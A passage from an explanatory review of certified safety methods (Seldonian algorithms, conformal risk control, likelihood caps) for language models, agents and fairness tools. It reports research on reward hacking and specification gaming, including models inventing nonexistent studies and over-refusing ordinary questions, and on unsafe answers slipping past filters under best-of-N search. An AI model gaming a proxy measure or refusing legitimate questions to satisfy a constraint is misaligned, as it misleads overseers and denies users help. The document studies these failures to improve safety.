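Chittepu and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. For Llama3.2-3B, they used GPT-4o mini to compare responses to 100 prompts. It rated HC-RLHF more helpful than Safe RLHF 55 times and less helpful 30 times. For harmlessness, the counts were 46 and 29, a difference that chance could plausibly produce. HC-RLHF also trained under a stricter effective limit, and Safe RLHF might have done as well with a stricter limit.

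They also trained the same model once with each method at five cost limits:

| Cost limit τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Exceeded | Exceeded |
| HC-RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |

Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a single trial cannot establish a failure rate. The pattern is plausible, since a method that aims directly at a limit will often slightly exceed it. However, the pessimistic training constraint could explain the whole difference, because the safety test only accepts or rejects a finished model.

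The direct check of the guarantee used the smallest model, 1,000 training records and δ = 0.1. None of 30 trials returned an unacceptable model. With 95% confidence, this rules out failure rates above about 9.5%, just enough to support the promised 10%. But the 30 training sets were resamples of one pool of data, so they varied less than fresh data would. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the failure rate would have been zero even without the test. The experiment shows that pessimistic training works in this case, but not that the test catches bad models.

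*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used exact binomial bounds to test rules for when a 2-billion-parameter model should decline to answer. One rule failed because its 8 errors in 22 relevant cases gave an upper bound of 56% on the error rate, above the limit of 50%. Another made 6 errors and passed with a bound of 47%.

### What the certificate covers

HC-RLHF certifies the average score that a learned cost model gives to responses, on prompts like those in the data. A model can meet a limit on this average and still cause rare, severe harm. If 99% of responses have a cost of −10 and 1% have a cost of 50, the average is −9.4, which meets a limit of −9. The t-test discussed earlier is also least reliable when a few rare values matter most. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a newer method also led by Chittepu, as constraining the distribution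 of costs instead of only its average.

A simpler option is to limit the share of responses whose cost is above zero. Each response is either above zero or not, so the exact binomial bound applies. If none of 4,000 responses had a cost above zero, the upper bound on that share at δ = 0.1 would be 0.06%.

That option requires a cost of zero to have a fixed meaning, which it lacks in HC-RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues left out the safe/harmful labels and trained their cost model only on comparisons. The comparison formula depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to every cost would fit the data equally well. A limit of 0 or −12 therefore has no fixed relation to what people consider harmful. Restoring the labels, as in Safe RLHF, would largely solve this.

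Even with the labels, the cost model makes mistakes. Dai and colleagues' cost models matched the human safety labels 85% to 96% of the time, and labelers agreed with each other on safety in only about two-thirds of comparisons. More test prompts make the estimate of the average score more precise, but they don't correct errors in the scores.

The guarantee also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test data. Chittepu and colleagues note that harmful prompts may become more common or that users may rephrase them to avoid detection. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) rewrote each harmful query in 25 ways and found that rephrasing could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

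### Bounding the average loss instead

Conformal risk control limits the expected loss on the next case. It requires a trained model with one adjustable setting λ, such as a threshold for declining to answer. Raising λ makes the system more cautious and must never increase the loss on any case. Given n calibration cases and a largest possible loss B, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the lowest λ for which

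( total loss on the n cases + B ) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. If the losses for all n + 1 cases were known, we could choose the lowest λ at which their average is at most α. When the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that λ is also at most α. In practice the next case's loss is unknown, so the method uses the largest possible loss, B, in its place. The resulting λ is at least as high, and raising λ cannot increase the loss.

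The spam filter from the previous section shows how this differs from a high-probability guarantee. With a limit of 5% and 500 held-out legitimate emails, conformal risk control lets the filter block 24 of them, because (24 + 1)/501 is just under 5%. The umbrella algorithm allows only 16. The conformal filter catches about 64% of spam instead of 57%, and its false positive rate averages 5.0% over many calibration sets, but about 47% of those sets give a filter whose true rate is above 5%. The umbrella algorithm limits that share to 5%.

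*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the expectation is over both the calibration data and the new case. This suits a company that recalibrates often or runs many separate systems, since good and bad calibration samples average out. A hospital that calibrates once and uses the result for years depends on a single sample, so it has more reason to want the Seldonian guarantee.

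Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the requirement that caution never increase the loss, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever α the user chose.

### Keeping a new policy close to a safe one

Conformal policy control, which Prinster and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, applies the idea to what a model does. The user needs a safe policy π₀, whose average loss is already known to be at most α, and an optimized policy π that nobody has yet deployed. The method caps how much more likely an action can be under the new policy:

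capped policy ∝ min( π(a|x), β π₀(a|x) ).

Suppose there are three possible answers to a prompt, and β = 2:

| Answer | Safe policy | Optimized policy | Cap | Capped policy, rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 140% | 47.6% |
| B | 29% | 20% | 58% | 47.6% |
| C | 1% | 60% | 2% | 4.8% |

The optimized policy doesn't need to be retrained. The system draws an answer from it, always keeps A or B, keeps C with probability 1/30, and draws again whenever it discards an answer. This lowers the probability of C, which the safe policy almost never gives, from 60% to 4.8%.

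To choose β, the method starts near zero, where the capped policy is a copy of the safe one, and raises it step by step. At each step it reweights records from the safe policy to estimate the capped policy's average loss, adding an allowance for the worst possible next case. It stops when the estimate exceeds α and keeps the last β that passed. The guarantee is

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

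where ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one calibration record were different. With α = 10%, B = 1 and ε = 5%, the bound is 14.5%, so the extra term can be substantial. The exact weights also take too much computation, and Prinster and colleagues approximate them in practice, which makes the guarantee approximate too.

In one of their three main experiments, on medical question answering, the system removed doubtful claims from GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to limit the share of remaining claims that were false. Stricter filtering can raise that share by removing true claims, so ordinary conformal risk control does not apply. A generalized version kept the share within the target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives, including Learn then Test. But Learn then Test provides a stronger, high-probability guarantee. This experiment did not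 use the likelihood cap.

The other two experiments did. In active learning, where an algorithm chooses which records to learn from, the cap kept violations of an artificial constraint at the 20% target on three data sets while prediction error fell. The biomolecular experiment used a language model with 14 million parameters and synthetic test functions designed to resemble sequence design. Without the cap, more than 80% of the proposed sequences were infeasible. A moderate cap made the search more efficient by wasting fewer attempts, but it still tolerated an infeasibility rate above 60%, so the result provides little evidence about settings where a violation injures someone.

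A likelihood cap can also regulate an existing model, which a Seldonian algorithm cannot do. If a vendor's model fails a hospital's safety test, the cap could make the model usable by keeping it close to current practice. The hospital would need a safe policy and a way to compute the probability of each answer under both that policy and the vendor's model.

A developer could also treat the capped policy as a candidate solution, choosing β on one set of prompts and then running a Seldonian safety test on another. This would replace a guarantee that holds on average with one that holds with high probability, but the algorithm might return No Solution Found.

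### Guarantees for answers and agents

Most other recent work certifies a rule for when a model should act or answer, without changing the model. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studied six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. The method tests confidence thresholds from the most cautious down and stops at the first failure, so its guarantee holds with high probability, whereas standard conformal risk control bounds only the expected risk.

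Kotte also calculates that a model with average error μ must decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of inputs to keep its error on answered cases within a limit α. The largest model had an average error of 24% on one name-extraction task. To meet a limit of 10%, it would have to decline at least 15.6% of inputs, even if it could identify its wrong answers perfectly. For limits of 20% or less, the best of three bounds certified only 80 of 716 combinations of model, data set, confidence score and limit. When Kotte applied thresholds from one data set to another, the error exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases.

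*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to an agent that operates a phone. A second model scores the risk of each proposed tap or keystroke. The agent proceeds if the score is below a calibrated threshold. Otherwise, a third model recommends stopping, reconsidering or asking the user.

Feng and colleagues' formula measures harmful executed actions as a share of all *proposed* actions, although they say that setting α = 1% means on average no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. If the agent carries out only a fifth of its proposals, up to 5% of the actions it carries out could be harmful. The limit also applies to each step rather than to the whole task, so a task with 20 proposed steps could involve 0.2 harmful actions on average.

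Long conversations raise a similar problem. If each turn is safe with probability at least 99%, multiplying the probabilities guarantees only an 82% chance that all of 20 turns are safe. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) derives tighter bounds by grouping similar conversation states. This approach requires assumptions about how safety changes from turn to turn.

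*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi, 2026) uses a version of the betting method to maintain a certificate at every round while the model continues to learn. It is meant for operators of small specialist models. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of harmful output for a single prompt. Its main advance is an efficient *lower* bound, which can prove that a model is too dangerous but cannot prove that it is safe.

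### Frontier models

No developer appears to have published a Seldonian certificate for a frontier model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and independent audits. One Anthropic risk report summarizes the overall risk in words, as "very low".

The closest work forecasts how often a model will misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared evaluation results for earlier GPT-5-series models with how often they misbehaved in ChatGPT, then used that relationship to predict the rates for GPT-5.4. Forecasts from simulated deployment were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but they do not bound the probability of a larger error.

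Finding a judge accurate enough to recognize rare violations is a bigger obstacle to a certificate than collecting enough data. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that 299 prompts without a harmful response are enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5% for a harm rate of 1%. The forecasting work looked for new kinds of misbehavior in at least about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic. Certifying that limit with the exact binomial bound would take about 100,000 randomly sampled conversations without a violation, which a large developer could collect. But if the judge wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, the flagged rate would be more than 30 times the limit. People could correct those errors by reviewing the flagged conversations, though they would not see the violations that the judge missed.

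## Does certifying a constraint only move the difficulty into writing it?

Language models are not the only case in which a safety test is only as good as its measure of harm. This leads to an objection to Seldonian algorithms in general:

1. The guarantee covers the constraint function g and nothing else.
2. The safety test needs a g that the data can measure.
3. Many harms escape any such g, because nobody foresaw them, nobody records them, or the records contain only a proxy, such as arrests in place of crimes.
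4. The hard part of making a system behave as intended therefore remains, and certification has only moved it into writing g.

The first premise is true by definition. Thomas and colleagues say their framework does not address "undesirable behavior that the user never considered". For example, the certified insulin policies slightly increased the time patients spent with high blood sugar. They write that this was undesirable, but "it is not the behavior that we instructed the Seldonian algorithm to avoid".

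The second premise has a minor exception, because a constraint on the decisions themselves, such as how many loans a bank approves, doesn't require a record of outcomes. The third premise holds more in some applications than in others. A missed tumor is itself the harm, and it usually shows up in later medical records. A chatbot developer has only a learned cost model to measure harm, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports that such models penalize harmless responses for containing words like "lock picking".

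Certifying a constraint does more than move the difficulty into writing it, because writing a constraint and finding a model that meets it are separate tasks. A Seldonian algorithm finds the model, which was the difficult task in the résumé example. The task of writing the constraint also arises outside Seldonian algorithms, and even outside machine learning. *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*, an issue of the *Alignment Newsletter*, compares it to ordinary programming and says that the specification problem is not unique to very advanced AI.

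### What happens to the things nobody mentioned

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that maximizes a score covering only some of the things a person cares about. Resources in the model are limited, so more of one thing means less of another. The paper proves that if the optimization settles on a final state, everything omitted from the score falls to its lowest possible level. Under certain conditions, if one of the omitted things can fall far enough, the person ends up worse off than before the machine started.

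Their example is a website that ranks content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four quantities. None can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100, so the best ranking reaches 5 on each. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the score, because those are easier to measure.

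Adding constraints to this example shows how much they can help:

| Constraint | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Well-being at least 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 | 4 | 17.0 |
| Diversity and well-being at least 4 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4 | 4 | 19.7 |
| Best possible ranking | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

A constraint protects only the quantities it covers, so diversity still falls to zero in the second row. But two rough limits recover nearly all of the lost value, and even limits of 2 instead of 4 would recover more than half. The designers can set these limits without knowing the ideal levels, but they have to measure both diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe well-being as extremely hard to measure.

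They also found that the person can do better by updating the score as results come in. Users can revise constraints in the same way. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a simulated cleaning agent learned two ways to exploit its reward. Penalizing both exploits removed them from the final policy and restored much of the intended performance. The researchers also proved a lower bound on that performance for a stricter version of the method, but the proof relies on an exact equation linking the reward, the intended reward and the penalty, which exists in this small world and is rarely available in real applications.

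Revision also can't begin until somebody notices the harm. That delay may be tolerable for a biased ranking, but not for a fatal insulin dose.

### Are constraints easier to write than objectives?

One reply is that a tolerance, unlike a penalty weight, has units that the user understands. Prinster and colleagues developed a different method with the same aim of replacing trial and error with a directly stated limit. A professor can say whether a gap of 0.05 grade points matters, and a student can dispute the answer, but neither could say much about a penalty weight of 4.9. The advantage disappears when g has no natural unit, as with the cost limit of −12 for language models. People can also agree on what 0.05 grade points means and still disagree about whether to tolerate it.

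Listing a few things a system must not do may also be easier than describing everything it should do. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2022) defends this approach for AI in general. It proposes keeping a system's goals separate from its safety constraints and basing the constraints on negative human rights, which protect people from harmful interference. It suggests starting with rights that already have wide support, such as the right to life and the protection of property.

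This gives a short list of prohibitions, but each one still needs a definition. Bajgar and Horenovsky propose that a behavior violates a right if a designated adjudication system would rule that it does, and that AI systems should learn to predict those rulings. A safety test could bound the rate of predicted violations, but the prediction would be another proxy. They call their proposal a partial contribution to the specification problem, which may also require suitable goals. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that goals still matter because an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a badly chosen reward.

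UMass Amherst replies that users often need only recognize and label bad outcomes, without knowing what causes them. This works well for harms that are visible soon after they occur, but badly for harms that resemble good outcomes, such as a chatbot's confident summary of a study that doesn't exist.

Defenders can also point out that "No Solution Found" (NSF) makes some failures visible. In the diabetes experiment, it revealed a conflict between the objective and a limit on high blood sugar, but only after someone thought to add that limit. If g misses the harm, the harmful model passes without a warning, and its certificate may discourage people from looking further.

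### What optimization does to an imperfect measure

The safety test remains valid for g no matter how hard the algorithm searched for its candidate. But testing on fresh records only guards against a candidate that looked safe by chance. If g leaves out some kind of harm, that harm goes unmeasured in both the candidate data and the safety data, and the search may favor models that cause it because they perform better.

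Suppose a social network wants the most engaging news feed that keeps reported abuse below a limit. The most engaging feeds might move abuse into private messages, where nobody reports it. The algorithm would then choose one of these feeds, and the test would correctly certify that reported abuse is low.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Whether the law holds depends on the measure's errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models a measure M as the true goal G plus an error, and examines G among options with a very high M. If G and the error are normally distributed and G varies more, G keeps rising with M. If the error is also independent of G and has a quarter of G's variance, G makes up about 80% of a very high score. In another example, extreme errors are much more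 common than extreme values of G and occur mostly where G is small, so pushing M up drives G toward its minimum.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler case of a harmless error. A measure that overstates the quality of every output by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so choosing the highest score does no damage. A constant error does matter in a constraint, because a constraint compares the measure with a fixed limit. If a hospital's records miss false alarms on 2% of tumors under every classifier, a certified limit of 10% on the recorded rate allows a true rate of up to 12%.

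Two experiments from 2026 show how far a proxy and true quality can diverge during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, a language model learned from checklist-based scores. On a separate set of medical questions, the score the researchers treated as true quality peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that true quality leveled off instead of falling, which they attribute to a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Even so, 41% to 66% of the gain in the proxy reward did not appear in their better measure of quality. The faults depended on the reward model. With one, the trained models invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. With the other, they did so in only 17% to 30% but left 67% to 98% of ordinary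 factual questions unanswered. A constraint on invented details alone would have favored the models that avoided answering.

These experiments concern the objective. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied an imperfect safety constraint, which is closer to the Seldonian case. Their system generates N answers to a prompt, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward score. Suppose that 1% of generated answers are unsafe, get past the filter and score higher than any safe answer could. The system then returns an unsafe answer with probability at least

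1 − 0.99ᴺ,

which is 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500. The filter makes mistakes at the same rate as before, but the search finds them more often.

Wachi and colleagues tested this with 714 prompts from benchmarks of harmful requests. A second classifier judged 9.1% of the returned answers unsafe for N = 1 and 13.4% for N = 256. With a different reward model, the share fell to 6.8% instead, so more search is not always harmful. The effect depends on whether the reward model tends to score the unsafe answers that the filter lets through above the safe ones.

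If the developer had defined g as the share of returned answers that the filter rejects, this system would pass a safety test given enough data, because it never returns such an answer. The certificate would be correct, but the second classifier would still label 13.4% of the answers unsafe. The developer should therefore test the complete system, including its final N and reward model, with a judge that was not used to select the answers. That judge will also make mistakes, and some may coincide with the filter's.

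Limiting the search also helps. Wachi and colleagues prove that if the system's choices stay close to the distribution of answers that pass the filter, the unsafe share stays below a bound that doesn't depend on N. Limiting the search cannot remove the unsafe answers that the filter accepts. With the second reward model, their cautious method returned more unsafe answers than ordinary selection (8.7% compared with 6.8%).

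Another remedy is to check the proxy regularly against a better measure. Wang and colleagues did this during training by replacing the proxy reward with the better measure on randomly chosen answers and adding a penalty for large discrepancies. With the expected penalty held constant, auditing 20% of answers instead of 2% raised the models' win rate by about 4 percentage points, while rare audits with severe penalties barely helped. When the audits targeted answers above a fixed threshold, there was a first sign that models learned to stay just below it. For a Seldonian algorithm, this suggests having people regularly examine a random sample of the model's decisions, including those that g counts as harmless.

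The risk is greatest when the search has a lot of freedom. A search that fits a straight line can adjust only two coefficients, so it has few ways to exploit a flaw in g, but reinforcement learning can change almost anything about how a language model responds.

### Reasonable constraints can conflict

Even when every quantity is measurable, a user may want things that cannot all be true. Suppose a tool predicts who will reoffend, and that 50% of group A and 20% of group B do. The user wants the groups to have equal precision (the share of high-risk labels that are correct), equal miss rates and equal false positive rates. For 1,000 people in each group, a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20% give:

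| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly labeled high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly labeled high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The first two rates leave no freedom in the third. For a group in which a share p reoffends,

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

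Alexandra Chouldechova published this equation in 2017, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. It means a tool that identifies at least some reoffenders can make all three rates equal only if the groups reoffend equally often or the tool never raises a false alarm. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result in 2016, that a risk score generally can't mean the same thing in both groups and also have the same average for each group's reoffenders and the same average for each group's non-reoffenders.

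Giving up one requirement still leaves the groups unequal on another measure. If both groups have a miss rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 10%, precision is 89% in group A and 67% in group B. This means the high-risk label is wrong for one in nine people who receive it in group A and one in three in group B.

Seldonian constraints allow tolerances, which can resolve the conflict. With miss rates of 20% in both groups and precision of 85% in A and 75% in B, the false positive rates are 14% and 7%, so a user who tolerates gaps of 10 percentage points could accept the tool. Better predictions also narrow the gap in false positive rates. With 95% precision and a 5% miss rate in both groups, the rates would be 5% and 1.25%.

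If the limits are too strict for any available model, the algorithm should return NSF, but the user won't learn from this result that the limits conflict. Thomas and colleagues list explaining why an algorithm returned NSF as an open problem, though in this example the user could use the equation above to find the conflict before training anything. Which requirement to relax is a moral and political question. Meeting a statistical definition of fairness also does not by itself make a decision fair, as a reviewer of RobinHood objected.

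### Who decides what is unacceptable?

UMass Amherst counts it as a strength that its software lets the user define unfair behavior, which is an improvement on software that imposes a single definition. But the user is typically a university, a lender or a court, while the people harmed by errors are applicants, borrowers and defendants. A court might want equal precision, so that "high-risk" means the same thing for everyone. A defendant in group A who would not have reoffended has more reason to want equal false positive rates. The framework doesn't require the court to consult defendants before choosing a definition.

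The user can also choose among many definitions of fairness. Thomas and colleagues list thirteen that a Seldonian algorithm could enforce. A company could test its model against all of them and publish only a test that the model passed. If the model violated all thirteen definitions and each test used δ = 5%, its chance of passing at least one test could be as high as 65%. A regulator could prevent this by requiring companies to commit to g and δ before they see the safety data.

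Designers also have influence, because they decide which statistics a user can put into a constraint. When they build in a legal rule, they may get it wrong, as Watkins and Chen argue happened with the four-fifths rule.

Bajgar and Horenovsky would take the decision away from users and designers. An international convention would list the protected rights, and the adjudication system would settle disputed cases. People outside the company could then challenge its definition of harm, and later rulings could cover cases the drafters had not imagined. They describe the regulatory part of the proposal as early and exploratory. The proposal also relies on broad agreement, which exists for the right to life but not for whether to equalize precision or false positive rates.

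Thomas and colleagues leave the choice to practitioners. For insulin treatment, they ask whether a slight increase in mildly low blood sugar is acceptable in return for a significant decrease in high blood sugar, and how to quantify "slight", "mildly" and "significant". A patient who lives alone and fears losing consciousness at night might answer differently from the physician. If the physician writes the answer as a limit on the hours spent below a certain blood sugar level, the patient can at least read it and object.
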